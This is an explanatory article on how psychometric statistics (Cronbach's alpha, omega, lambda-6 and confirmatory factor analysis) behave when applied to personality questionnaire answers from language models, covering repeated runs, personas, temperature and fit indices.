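# Cronbach's alpha and confirmatory factor analysis on questionnaire answers from language models

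## How questionnaires are given to language models and scored

Psychologists measure personality mostly by asking people to rate short statements about themselves. Since 2022, researchers have given the same statements to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They treat the models' numerical answers much as they would treat people's, adding them into scores and checking the scores with two statistical methods from psychology. Cronbach's alpha is computed from how strongly the answers to different statements vary together. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the answers group in the way the questionnaire's designers predicted. Researchers then cite good values as evidence that the questionnaire measures something in the model.

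Researchers began giving questionnaires to language models around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In June 2022, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) presented a Big Five test for language models in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. The Big Five are the traits used in most personality research: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A few months later, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) studied GPT-3 as if it were a person in *Who is GPT-3?*. The average age in the model's answers was 27.5, and two thirds of its answers gave its gender as female.

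Researchers give questionnaires to language models because they are curious about a model's character, concerned about its safety, or looking for a substitute for human participants, who are slow and expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, reasoned that a chatbot could manipulate a vulnerable user without producing an offensive sentence, so they tested GPT-3 and its successors for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. All five of their models, now superseded, scored above the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism. *Out of One, Many* (2022) used GPT-3 to answer surveys in place of people. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, gave versions of all three reasons for using a battery of thirteen questionnaires. The reasons have lasted, and Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological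 Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, say their study of 56 models matters for usability, safety and the replacement of human participants.

### From answers to a score

A questionnaire is made up of items, each a statement or question with a fixed set of possible answers. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a free public collection of items. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten items on extraversion, including "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot." Respondents rate each item as a description of themselves, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

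"Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed item because agreement indicates high extraversion, while "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates low extraversion. On a 1 to 5 rating, the researcher flips each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6, so that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4 and 3 stays 3. Someone who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore gets 4 points for each. The researcher then sums the values, following the IPIP rule. The ten items make up a scale, a set of items whose answers the researcher adds or averages into one score for one trait. Here the score runs from 10 to 50.

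Keying affects how much a response habit can distort a score. Five of the ten extraversion items are forward-keyed and five are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who answers 5 to everything gets 25 points from the first five and 5 from the others, where a 5 counts as 1. The total is 30, the middle of the range. If all ten items were forward-keyed, the same answers would score 50 and suggest extreme extraversion. Psychologists call this habit response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the rating scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

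Extraversion is a trait, an unobserved property that the scale is meant to measure. Statisticians also call this a latent variable. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) explain the reasoning behind such measurement in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. The researcher observes the answers, assumes that the trait causes them, and infers the trait from them.

That inference requires the questionnaire to be both reliable and valid. *Validity & Reliability*, from the University of Edinburgh psychology course uoepsy, defines reliability as how consistently an instrument measures whatever it is measuring, and validity as whether it measures what we think it measures. A scale can therefore be reliable without being valid. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, gives an extreme example in which every answer on a personality test is replaced with the same number,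 making the result perfectly reliable but useless. In a more realistic case, a group of people differ only in how readily they agree with statements. Their scores on ten forward-keyed extraversion items will be consistent but will have nothing to do with extraversion.

Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores. According to the profession's testing standards, in APA's *Validity*, researchers evaluate a particular interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself. Decades of evidence from people therefore do not automatically apply to a model. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a researcher who scores a model on a human scale has already assumed that the trait exists in the model and that the scale measures it as it does in people.

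### Rows and columns

Both statistics start from the same kind of table. Each column is an item and each row is one complete set of answers. Here are four invented people and four of the extraversion items, with the reverse-keyed answers already flipped:

| | Am the life of the party | Start conversations | Don't talk a lot (flipped) | Keep in the background (flipped) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
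| Person 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

People with high values in one column tend to have high values in the others. Alpha and factor analysis are calculated from this covariance between columns, which exists only because the rows differ. With four identical rows, no column would vary, and neither method could be computed.

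Alpha can't be computed from a single row of answers, which is all that several early studies had for each model. Li and colleagues gave a model each item with the answer options in every possible order and sampled three answers per order. For a five-option item that makes 360 answers, which they averaged into one number. Averaging makes the score steadier but still leaves one row per model. Jiang and colleagues reported what they called internal consistency, a term psychologists also use for what alpha measures. They used it for a different quantity, the spread of one model's answers across the items of one trait, which can be computed from a single respondent.

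In human research a row is a person, and nobody has to decide that. With a language model the researcher decides, and four kinds of row are in use:

- A repeated run: the researcher asks the same model the same thing again. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) put every item to each model 30 times.
- A prompt variant: the instructions, option order, format or language change, and the role does not. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) listed the options from high to low in one version and from low to high in the other.
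- A persona: the researcher tells the model to answer as a described person. The description can be very thin; *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) made 250 personas out of a title and a surname.
- A different model: Meyer and colleagues had 56 models and therefore 56 rows.

Many studies combine several ways of getting multiple rows of answers from one model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) ran each model several times each in Chinese and English. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with different instructions and answer formats, for 1,250 rows per model. They reused the same combinations across questionnaires so that they could match rows between tests. Two rows for the same model may differ because of the biography,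 the wording, or both.

It is an open question whether each row of answers counts as a separate respondent. Peereboom and colleagues describe two views. A model trained on many people's writing might represent a population, with each run drawing one member from it. Or the model might be more like one average individual, in which case 400 runs are 400 answer sheets from the same person, and a questionnaire cannot be validated on a single person. The formulas give a number under either view, but Peereboom and colleagues assumed the first for their study.

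Personas and prompt variants complicate this further. A human participant exists before the questionnaire is given, but Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Unsampled Truth* that a model's prompt contains both the questionnaire and the description of the respondent, and that nothing inside the model keeps the two apart.

### Settings that shape the table

When a model answers a questionnaire item such as "Am the life of the party", it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, for example 60% to "4", 30% to "3" and 10% to "5". The software then draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and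 2%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable answer, so every repeated run should look the same.

When the respondents are repeated runs of one model, the researcher controls how much they differ by setting the temperature. Miotto and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 100 answers to each item at ten temperatures above zero. The standard deviation of its honesty-humility scores was 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.24 at 1.0, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 in the human samples. Using personas does not remove the problem of low variation. In *Out of One, Many*, GPT-3 identified every simulated respondent as white at a temperature of 0.001.

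Temperature settings vary widely between studies. Peereboom and colleagues drew a new temperature between 0 and 1 for each of their 401 runs per model. Huang and colleagues set it to 0, or 0.01 where the software did not allow 0, and shuffled the items before each of ten runs, so their runs were in effect prompt variants that differed mainly in question order. Some newer models accept only their default temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano accept only 1.0. A table comparing models may therefore mix temperatures unintentionally.

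The next choice is how to read the answer. Researchers can let the model write a response and look for the number in it, or they can read the probabilities of the options directly, without sampling. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options by probability and recorded the top one, which in the example above is always a 4. This removes the chance variation between repeated runs, which is one reason they needed so many different prompts. Schwager and colleagues kept the whole distribution, arguing that a single answer discards the model's uncertainty. Both approaches need access to the probabilities, which is easiest with models whose weights are public. The survey software in *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) also supports a third method, which is to let the model answer freely and classify the text afterwards.

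These readings can disagree. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's first-word probabilities did not match the answers it wrote out. This could happen when a model's reply would begin "As an AI". The model still gives "4" and "5" some small probability, so ranking the options would still select one of them.

Items can be presented separately or jointly. In separate presentation, each item gets a new conversation, so the model can't see its other answers. The basic prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) is typical. It contains instructions, the rating scale, one item, and a request for a single integer. In joint presentation, all the items share a conversation, either one after another or in one list, and earlier answers can influence later ones. Computing time is one factor in the choice. When Kreutner and colleagues put 16 questions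 to a large Llama model in the roles of 7,530 survey participants, the list took about an hour and a half, separate items took nearly three and a half hours, and asking in sequence took nine and a half hours.

According to IPIP, the order of items and the number of response options generally do not matter very much for people. For GPT-3, seeing its own earlier answers mattered a great deal. Miotto and colleagues gave it the items of a values questionnaire separately, and then again with all previous items and answers included in the prompt. The average importance it gave to security fell from 5.87 to 2.69 on a six-point scale, and the correlation between its scores for achievement and power rose from 0.17 to 0.92. They interpreted the greater coherence as a move towards human behaviour, since people also remember their earlier answers when filling in a form. The results also fit a simpler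 explanation, that a chance answer early in a run stays in the prompt and influences later answers. This cannot happen when items are presented separately. If the prompt and temperature also stay fixed across runs, every answer is an independent draw, so answers from the same run are no more related than answers from different runs, and grouping them into one row of data is arbitrary.

Models sometimes decline to answer, or answer with something other than a number. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports 50 attempts at a six-trait personality test at each of three temperatures, which produced one, five and two usable sets of answers. Refusals are no longer that common, and researchers have handled them in various ways. Huang and colleagues told their models to reply only with numbers. Li and colleagues wrote rules for unclear replies, one of which counted a reply that only repeated the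 statement as agreement. Peereboom and colleagues deleted invalid responses, removing 14 of 401 for GPT-4 and none for a later version. The 25-model study of 2026 retried technical failures until an answer came, but a few refusals from two providers' safety filters persisted.

Each of these repairs changes the table. Deleting failed runs keeps only the rows in which the model described itself, which may differ from the rest. The rule about repeated statements adds agreement that the model never expressed to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as a response bias would.

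## Cronbach's alpha and where its value comes from

Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a scale's total score from a single table of answers. Lee Cronbach's 1951 paper made it famous, but he did not invent it. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* (Sijtsma, 2009) traces it to Kuder and Richardson, who published a version for right-or-wrong items in 1937, and to Guttman, who derived the general form in 1945. The article's sequel, *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021), reports that Cronbach's paper had 51,327 Google Scholar citations by May 2021.

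For a scale of k items the formula is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The variance of a column is the sum of the squared distances of its values from their mean, divided by the number of rows minus one. In the table of four invented people above, the four items have variances of 1.67, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.92, which add up to 7.08 before rounding. The total scores of 18, 7, 13 and 17 have a variance of 24.92. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 7.08/24.92), or 0.95.

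The formula compares the variance of the total score with the variance it would have if the items were unrelated. The variances of unrelated items add up to the variance of the total, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. When the same people score high on every item, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, so the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1.

### The average covariance

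A little algebra shows what drives the result. The covariance of two items is the average product of their distances from their own means. The variance of a total equals the sum of the item variances plus the covariance of every pair of items, with each pair counted twice. That makes k(k − 1) covariances. With v for the average item variance and c for the average covariance:

variance of the total = k × v + k(k − 1) × c

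The bracket in the original formula is the part of this variance that comes from covariances, k(k − 1) × c, divided by the whole. Multiplying by k/(k − 1) cancels the k − 1 and leaves:

alpha = k² × c / variance of the total = k × c / (v + (k − 1) × c)

In the example the average covariance is 1.486, and 16 × 1.486 / 24.92 gives 0.95 again.

So alpha depends only on the number of items, their average variance and their average covariance. Sijtsma used invented covariance tables to show how little alpha reveals about a scale's structure. In one set, six items always shared a single factor, or unobserved variable, but alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.20 as the covariance between items fell from 0.15 to 0.01. In a second set, the six items formed three unrelated pairs, two unrelated groups of three, or one group of six. The sum of the covariances was the same each time, so alpha was 0.533 in all three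 cases. A longer scale gets a higher alpha from items of similar quality, and with twelve items alpha was 0.77 for all three structures.

Alpha is negative when the average covariance between items is below zero, for instance because a researcher forgot to flip the scores on reverse-keyed items.

### When alpha is a lower bound

The argument connecting alpha to reliability comes from classical test theory, where a person's true score is the average score they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test. Error is the difference between an actual score and that average. Reliability is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from differences in true scores. It equals the correlation between two parallel tests, meaning versions with the same true score for each person and the same overall variance.

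True scores can't be observed directly, but if the errors on different items are uncorrelated, two items covary only because their true scores do. Sijtsma and Pfadt derive uncorrelated errors from a more basic assumption, that for any given person, scores on different measures are independent of one another. Under that assumption, alpha is never higher than reliability, a result known as Guttman's theorem.

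For alpha to equal reliability, the items must also be essentially tau-equivalent, meaning that the true scores on any two items differ by the same constant for every respondent. For example, everyone's true score on "Start conversations" might be half a point below their true score on "Am the life of the party". All pairs of items then have the same covariance. Real questionnaires never quite meet this condition, so alpha underestimates their reliability.

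The gap between alpha and reliability is usually small for a scale whose items share one factor, but it can be very large. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the example of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. These are nearly uncorrelated among adults, so alpha is about 0. But each measurement would come out nearly the same if repeated, so the reliability of the total is close to 1.

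The theorem applies to whole populations. In a sample, alpha can exceed the true reliability by chance, although on average it is slightly below its population value.

### Omega, lambda-6 and the argument over alpha

Researchers often report two other coefficients beside alpha in studies of language models. Both subtract an estimate of the error variance from the variance of the total. For Guttman's lambda-6, the researcher predicts each item from all the others by regression, adds up the variances of the prediction errors, divides the sum by the variance of the total and subtracts the result from 1.

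McDonald's omega uses a factor model instead. Each item has a loading, the strength of its relation to a factor, and a unique variance that no factor explains. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, distinguish two versions:

omega total = 1 − sum of the unique variances / variance of the total

omega hierarchical = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total

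The general factor is one that all the items share. If it is the only factor, the two versions give the same value. Serapio-García and colleagues, who report alpha, lambda-6 and omega for 18 language models, give a formula for omega hierarchical that does not match the standard definition.

The second version, omega hierarchical, distinguishes a test with one factor from a test with several unrelated factors, which many researchers wrongly expect alpha to do. Revelle and Zinbarg computed it for Sijtsma's three artificial tests, which all have an alpha of 0.533. It was 0.53 for the test with one factor, 0 for the test with two unrelated factors, and 0.05 for the test with three. They note that a confirmatory model would reduce the 0.05 to 0.

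Their paper was one of the replies to Sijtsma, who made two complaints in 2009. One was that researchers treat a high alpha as evidence that the items measure the same thing, which they call "internal consistency". The artificial tests show that this reading is wrong, and those who replied to Sijtsma agree with him on this point. Papers on language models still commonly introduce alpha as a measure of internal consistency.

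The other complaint was that better lower bounds exist. Sijtsma recommended the greatest lower bound, the smallest reliability that the observed covariances allow if errors do not correlate. In a survey of 828 people who lived near a foul-smelling factory, alpha for eight items on how they coped was 0.778 and the greatest lower bound was 0.852. Revelle and Zinbarg preferred omega total, which gave the highest estimate in most of the nine data sets they compared. Sijtsma, the main advocate of the greatest lower bound, has since stopped recommending it. Sijtsma and Pfadt cite simulations in which it and a related coefficient overestimated reliability in 78% to 100% of samples. Lambda-6 also overestimates reliability, though less severely, and *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* warns that this bias grows with the number of items.

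In 2021 the debate turned to whether researchers should stop using alpha. Sijtsma and Pfadt defended it as a modest safeguard against overestimating reliability. Cho (2021), in *Neither Cronbach's Alpha nor McDonald's Omega*, replied that researchers want accurate estimates rather than cautious ones, that several other coefficients are more accurate, and that coefficients based on factor models may overfit. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, a later defence of simple totals, concedes that alpha is one of many lower bounds on reliability and not the best of them.

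Much of the debate over alpha concerns differences of a few hundredths, but the dispute about correlated errors matters more for language models. Critics of alpha point out that something other than the trait, such as a wish to look good, can push several answers in the same direction. If that counts as error, then the errors correlate and alpha can exceed reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that classical test theory puts every systematic influence into the true score, wanted or unwanted. On their account, reliability belongs to a particular combination of test, group and procedure, so it changes if the same people take the same test in a noisy room. With a language model, the researcher chooses both the group and the procedure. Sijtsma and Pfadt are right about the theory, but it means that a high alpha may come entirely from an unwanted influence.

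### Repeated runs of a fixed prompt

The following results for language models come from applying the formula to model answers, not from a published study. If one model answers each item separately, with the same prompt and the same temperature above zero, every answer is an independent draw. Every covariance between items is therefore 0 in expectation, and so is alpha.

This holds however stable the model is. Suppose one model answers each item with 4 in 99 runs out of 100, and another picks evenly among the five options each time. The first model's scores are much steadier, but alpha is 0 for both.

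Reliability is also 0 here, unlike in the shoe-size example, where people differ. All runs use the same model and prompt and have the same true score, so none of the variance in the totals comes from true scores. The coefficient fails because it describes how well a test separates respondents, and the table contains only one respondent.

Repeated runs of a language model are close to the ideal experiment of classical test theory. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, a response to Cho and other commentators, describe endless independent repetitions as a thought model that nobody can test on human beings, because people remember and get practice. A language model in a fresh conversation does neither, so its average score over many runs directly estimates its true score, and the standard deviation of its scores across runs gives the size of the error. Anyone who wants to know how steady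 a model's answers are can report that standard deviation and leave out alpha.

Alpha also doesn't measure whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes consistency between items, which it associates with alpha, from consistency within an item, which it tests by asking the same question in different forms. A model might change its answer when "yes or no" becomes "true or false" and still have a high alpha across items, or keep the same answer and have a low one.

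Even when the true alpha is 0, the alpha computed from a finite table will seldom be exactly 0. Sijtsma and Pfadt give a formula for the average sample alpha, assuming normally distributed scores. When the true value is 0, it reduces to −2/(N − 3) for N runs, which is −0.07 for 30 runs. Alphas from individual tables vary widely around this average. Under the sampling distribution in the *Rejoinder*, about one table in twenty with 30 runs and ten items would have an alpha above 0.34 by chance. With 400 runs, that threshold falls to 0.11. These numbers are approximate because five-point answers are not normally distributed, but a modest alpha from a few dozen runs is weak evidence that any items covary.

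Omega and lambda-6, two alternatives to alpha, do not help when the answers are independent. Omega depends on a common factor, and independent answers have none. Lambda-6 is also 0 when there are very many runs. With few runs it can be misleadingly high, because regressing each item on the others explains some of its variance by chance. With 30 runs of ten unrelated items, lambda-6 would average a little over 0.25.

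At a temperature of 0, every run should give identical answers, so the formula divides zero by zero and alpha is undefined. If only one of the ten items varies, the variance of the total equals that item's variance, and alpha is exactly 0.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) observe in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* that repeating the same prompt many times gives nearly uniform responses, which are of little use for statistical inference. So they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now superseded, with personas instead. Serapio-García and colleagues used short biographies for a similar reason, to "create necessary variation".

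### Personas as rows

Suppose that each row now has its own persona, still with separate presentation. In the simplest model, an answer is the sum of three things: the item's average, a shift that the persona adds to every item, and a residual that is independent from item to item. Let P be the variance of the shift across personas and R the variance of the residual. Any two items have only the shift in common, so their covariance is P, while the variance of each item is P + R. With these values for c and v, the formula becomes:

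alpha = k × P / (k × P + R)

Here is an invented example with ten items and a residual variance of 0.5.

| Persona variance | Standard deviation of the shift, in rating points | Correlation between two items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The model and the items are the same in every line. Serapio-García and colleagues adopted a scheme in which alpha values below 0.50 are unacceptable and values of 0.90 or more are excellent. By that scheme, the scale goes from unacceptable to excellent because the personas are more varied. Two personas would be enough to make alpha excellent. If half the prompts describe an outgoing person and half a reserved one, and the description moves every answer 0.7 points up or down, the persona variance is 0.49 and alpha is 0.91.

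In human samples too, a scale is less reliable in a group of similar people than in a mixed one. But a psychologist who recruits from a population gets the variation that already exists there. With personas, the researcher chooses how much variation to include, and there is no right amount to match unless the personas are modeled on a particular population.

A longer questionnaire also raises alpha. With a persona variance of 0.02, the personas in this example differ by about a seventh of a rating point, and two items correlate at 0.04. Alpha is then only 0.29 with ten items, but 0.71 with sixty, which is the number per trait in the 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models. The sixty-item scale therefore passes the common threshold of 0.70 for an acceptable alpha, which Petrov and colleagues used.

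Omega has the same problem, because in this simple model every item has the same loading on the persona factor, so both versions of omega equal alpha. Neither alpha nor omega identifies what the shift is, and it could be extraversion or, on a scale of forward-keyed items, response bias.

Real personas also react to particular items. A persona described as a musician who hates crowds might consistently rate one extraversion item high and another low. Such reactions are part of the persona's true score because they recur in every repetition, but the items do not share them, so they count towards R in the formula for alpha. This makes alpha lower than reliability, as in the shoe-size problem but on a smaller scale.

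Petrov and colleagues asked each item of each persona once, at a temperature of 0, and Serapio-García and colleagues recorded the most probable option. Both procedures remove randomness from the answers, so the same prompt should produce the same answer again. Provided the personas differ at all, reliability in the classical sense is then close to 1 by design, and a researcher learns nothing more about it from knowing that alpha is a lower bound. A low alpha in such a study means that the items do not rise and fall together across personas, not that the answers are noisy. Reliability could be much lower if a repetition is supposed to include a new wording of the instructions, but estimating it would require a different procedure, in which the wording varies within each persona.

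### Items that share a conversation

Presenting items together can make their answers covary even without personas. Suppose the model answers ten items in one conversation, always from the same starting prompt. Every run has the same true score, so reliability is still 0, but a chance answer to one item can influence the answers to later items.

Suppose carry-over makes each answer keep half of the previous answer's distance from its average, with fresh random variation added and the same total variance for every item. Neighbouring items then correlate at 0.5, items two places apart at 0.25, and the correlation keeps halving with each further place. The average correlation over all pairs is only 0.18, yet alpha is 0.68. If a high answer instead made the next one lower, alpha could fall below zero.

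An alpha of 0.68 with a reliability of 0 is consistent with Guttman's theorem, because the theorem assumes that a given respondent's answers to different items are independent, and here each answer depends on the one before. When the items are presented jointly, the first few answers could reasonably be said to turn the run into a respondent of its own, a slightly more outgoing version of the model that then stays in character. The coherence of that character within one conversation may be worth studying, but the character arose by chance and is gone in the next conversation, so it cannot be a lasting trait of the model.

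There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. When Miotto and colleagues showed GPT-3 its earlier answers, two of its scores became much more closely correlated. Petrov and colleagues cite that study as finding no statistically significant difference in aggregate scores, which is hard to reconcile with the large fall the study recorded in the importance of security. Aggregate scores are a poor measure of the effect anyway, because the averages could stay the same while the covariances, and therefore alpha, rose sharply.

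When a study combines personas with joint presentation, items can covary because of persona shifts or carry-over. Several runs per persona can separate these two sources, while a single run per persona cannot. Among runs with the same persona, prompt and item order, the persona's shift is constant, so any covariance between items beyond chance must come from carry-over.

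## Confirmatory factor analysis and how it fails on model answers

Alpha reduces the covariances between items to a single average, while confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) uses each one separately. The researcher states in advance which items depend on which trait, and CFA tests whether that structure could have produced the observed covariances.

### The factor model

CFA starts from an equation for each item, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write out for a personality test:

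answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The factor is the respondent's unobserved level of the trait. The intercept is the average answer at a factor score of zero, and the error is whatever affects this item alone. In the standard version, errors on different items do not correlate.

Here is an invented example with two IPIP items on extraversion and two on neuroticism, all rescaled to a variance of 1:

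| Item | Factor | Loading | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | Extraversion | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Start conversations | Extraversion | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Get stressed out easily | Neuroticism | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Worry about things | Neuroticism | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Suppose the two factors correlate at −0.3. The covariance of two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings, so the extraversion items have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For items on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the factor correlation, so "Am the life of the party" and "Worry about things" have a covariance of 0.8 × (−0.3) × 0.6, or about −0.14. Each item's variance is its squared loading plus its error variance.

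Matrix notation puts all of this on one line:

implied covariance matrix = Λ Φ Λᵀ + Θ

Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns swapped, and Θ holds the error variances. The researcher expresses the hypothesis by setting some loadings in Λ to zero. In the example, these are the loadings of the two extraversion items on neuroticism and of the two neuroticism items on extraversion.

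Four items have ten variances and covariances, and this factor model has nine unknowns: four loadings, four error variances and the factor correlation. The difference leaves one degree of freedom, so the data can fail to fit the model in only one way. The model requires two products of the covariances between extraversion and neuroticism items to be equal, here (−0.192) × (−0.126) and (−0.144) × (−0.168). Ten items on one factor have 55 variances and covariances and 20 unknowns, which leaves 35 degrees of freedom.

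Software adjusts the unknowns until the implied matrix is as close as possible to the observed one. The usual measure of closeness is the maximum likelihood discrepancy:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + trace(SΣ⁻¹) − p

S is the observed matrix, Σ is the implied matrix, and p is the number of items. The bars denote the determinant, which is zero when an item never varies or when the other items predict it exactly. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. F is 0 when the two matrices are identical.

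### Exploratory analysis and principal components

In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), every item may load on every factor, and the researcher chooses the number of factors after looking at the data. One common method, parallel analysis, keeps the factors that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size would. EFA describes a pattern rather than testing a prediction. It is most useful after a CFA has failed, because it can show how the items actually group.

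Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) in place of factor analysis, but PCA has no error term. Its components are weighted sums of the items, chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible, including variance unique to single items. For example, if four items all correlate at 0.5, each loads 0.71 on a common factor but 0.79 on the first principal component. Even with ten unrelated items, the first five components account for at least half of the variance. Sühr and colleagues use PCA to estimate what they call factor loadings for GPT-4. This allows a rough comparison with loadings from people, but it doesn't test the factor equation they start from.

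### Measures of fit

The oldest test of a CFA multiplies the discrepancy by the number of rows, N, minus one:

chi-square = (N − 1) × F

If the structure is exactly right, the rows are independent and the answers follow a normal distribution, chi-square will on average be close to the degrees of freedom. A value too high to be plausible by chance, usually at the 5% level, rejects the structure. No structure is exactly right for real questionnaires, so with enough rows the test rejects nearly all of them. Researchers therefore also report indices of approximate fit:

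RMSEA = √[(chi-square − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (chi-square − df) / (baseline chi-square − baseline df)

SRMR = √(average squared difference between observed and implied correlations)

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom (df), and is set to 0 when chi-square is below df. CFI, the comparative fit index, measures how much the model improves on a baseline in which no items correlate. SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is the typical error in a predicted correlation.

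The most cited cutoffs come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler, which suggested a CFI of about 0.95 or higher, an RMSEA of about 0.06 or lower and an SRMR of about 0.08 or lower. Researchers apply these cutoffs loosely. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, cites the same study for an RMSEA below 0.05. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) accepts a CFI above 0.90 and calls the overall fit adequate if two of four criteria are met.

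The fit indices often conflict. Vogelsmeier and colleagues gave a 44-item questionnaire on study habits to five language models, all now superseded. Each model answered as about 1,000 invented students. The answers from Gemini 2 Flash had an SRMR of 0.06, which passes, but a CFI of 0.81 and an RMSEA of 0.14, which clearly fail.

Human answers miss the cutoffs too. In the study by Peereboom and colleagues, the answers of 365 people to a six-trait personality questionnaire gave a CFI of 0.75. The same CFI from a language model on that questionnaire would therefore not distinguish it from people.

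The fit indices also don't depend on the signs of the loadings. Suppose respondents differ only in how readily they agree with statements, and five of ten extraversion items are reverse-keyed. After the reverse-keyed answers are flipped, a single factor fits perfectly, with five positive loadings and five negative ones, but alpha for the same data is negative. Anyone who reads the fit indices without checking the loadings would mistake response bias for extraversion.

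### High alpha and poor fit

Very different patterns of covariance can give the same alpha, as Sijtsma's artificial tests showed. High alpha can even make poor fit more likely. Suppose ten items form two groups of five, each group has its own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. A researcher wrongly fits a single factor to all ten. With an unlimited number of respondents, the results would be:

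| Loading of every item on its own factor | Alpha | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The researcher makes the same mistake in both rows. When loadings are strong, the items have little error variance, so a small error in a predicted correlation is easy to detect. When loadings are weak, the items barely correlate, and almost any structure predicts their correlations well. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox.

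Petrov and colleagues recognised this paradox in their persona data from GPT-3.5. With personas based on demographic details, most loadings were below 0.50, yet RMSEA was 0.06, the same as for human answers. The IFI, a fit index similar to CFI but less prone to the paradox, was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for people.

Recent studies that pool many language models have found the opposite combination, high alpha with poor fit. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, alphas ran from 0.930 to 0.974 and the CFI of a strict CFA was 0.528. A 40-item scale in the study by Einwiller and colleagues had an alpha of 0.952, a CFI of 0.558 and an RMSEA of 0.137. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn more generally that overly coherent answers from language models make reliability look better than it would in people, while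 a factor model fitted to those answers may converge on a different solution.

The paradox also complicates one of Einwiller and colleagues' conclusions. They collected answers both as ratings and as free text that other language models then rated, and found better fit for free text on nearly every scale. They suggest that free-text answers have a structure closer to that of people's answers. On their scale of right-wing authoritarianism, RMSEA improved from 0.140 to 0.099 with free text, but alpha fell from 0.795 to 0.471 and CFI worsened slightly, from 0.562 to 0.509. Weaker correlations between items would explain all three changes.

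### When the estimation fails

Often a CFA on answers from a language model produces no usable fit indices at all.

The simplest cause is an item with the same answer in every row. It has no variance, so its correlations are undefined, the determinant of S is zero and F has no value. Peereboom and colleagues had to leave out one version of GPT-4 for this reason, and Sühr and colleagues dropped 18 of 60 items from their PCA. Dropping items makes the calculation possible, but the result then describes a shorter questionnaire. With repeated runs, the dropped items are also the ones the language model answered most consistently.

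Researchers usually check first whether the items correlate enough to be worth analysing. Bartlett's test checks whether all the correlations could be zero. Like chi-square, it becomes more sensitive as rows are added. With 400 rows of ten items, correlations of around 0.06 are enough to pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the items are worth analysing.

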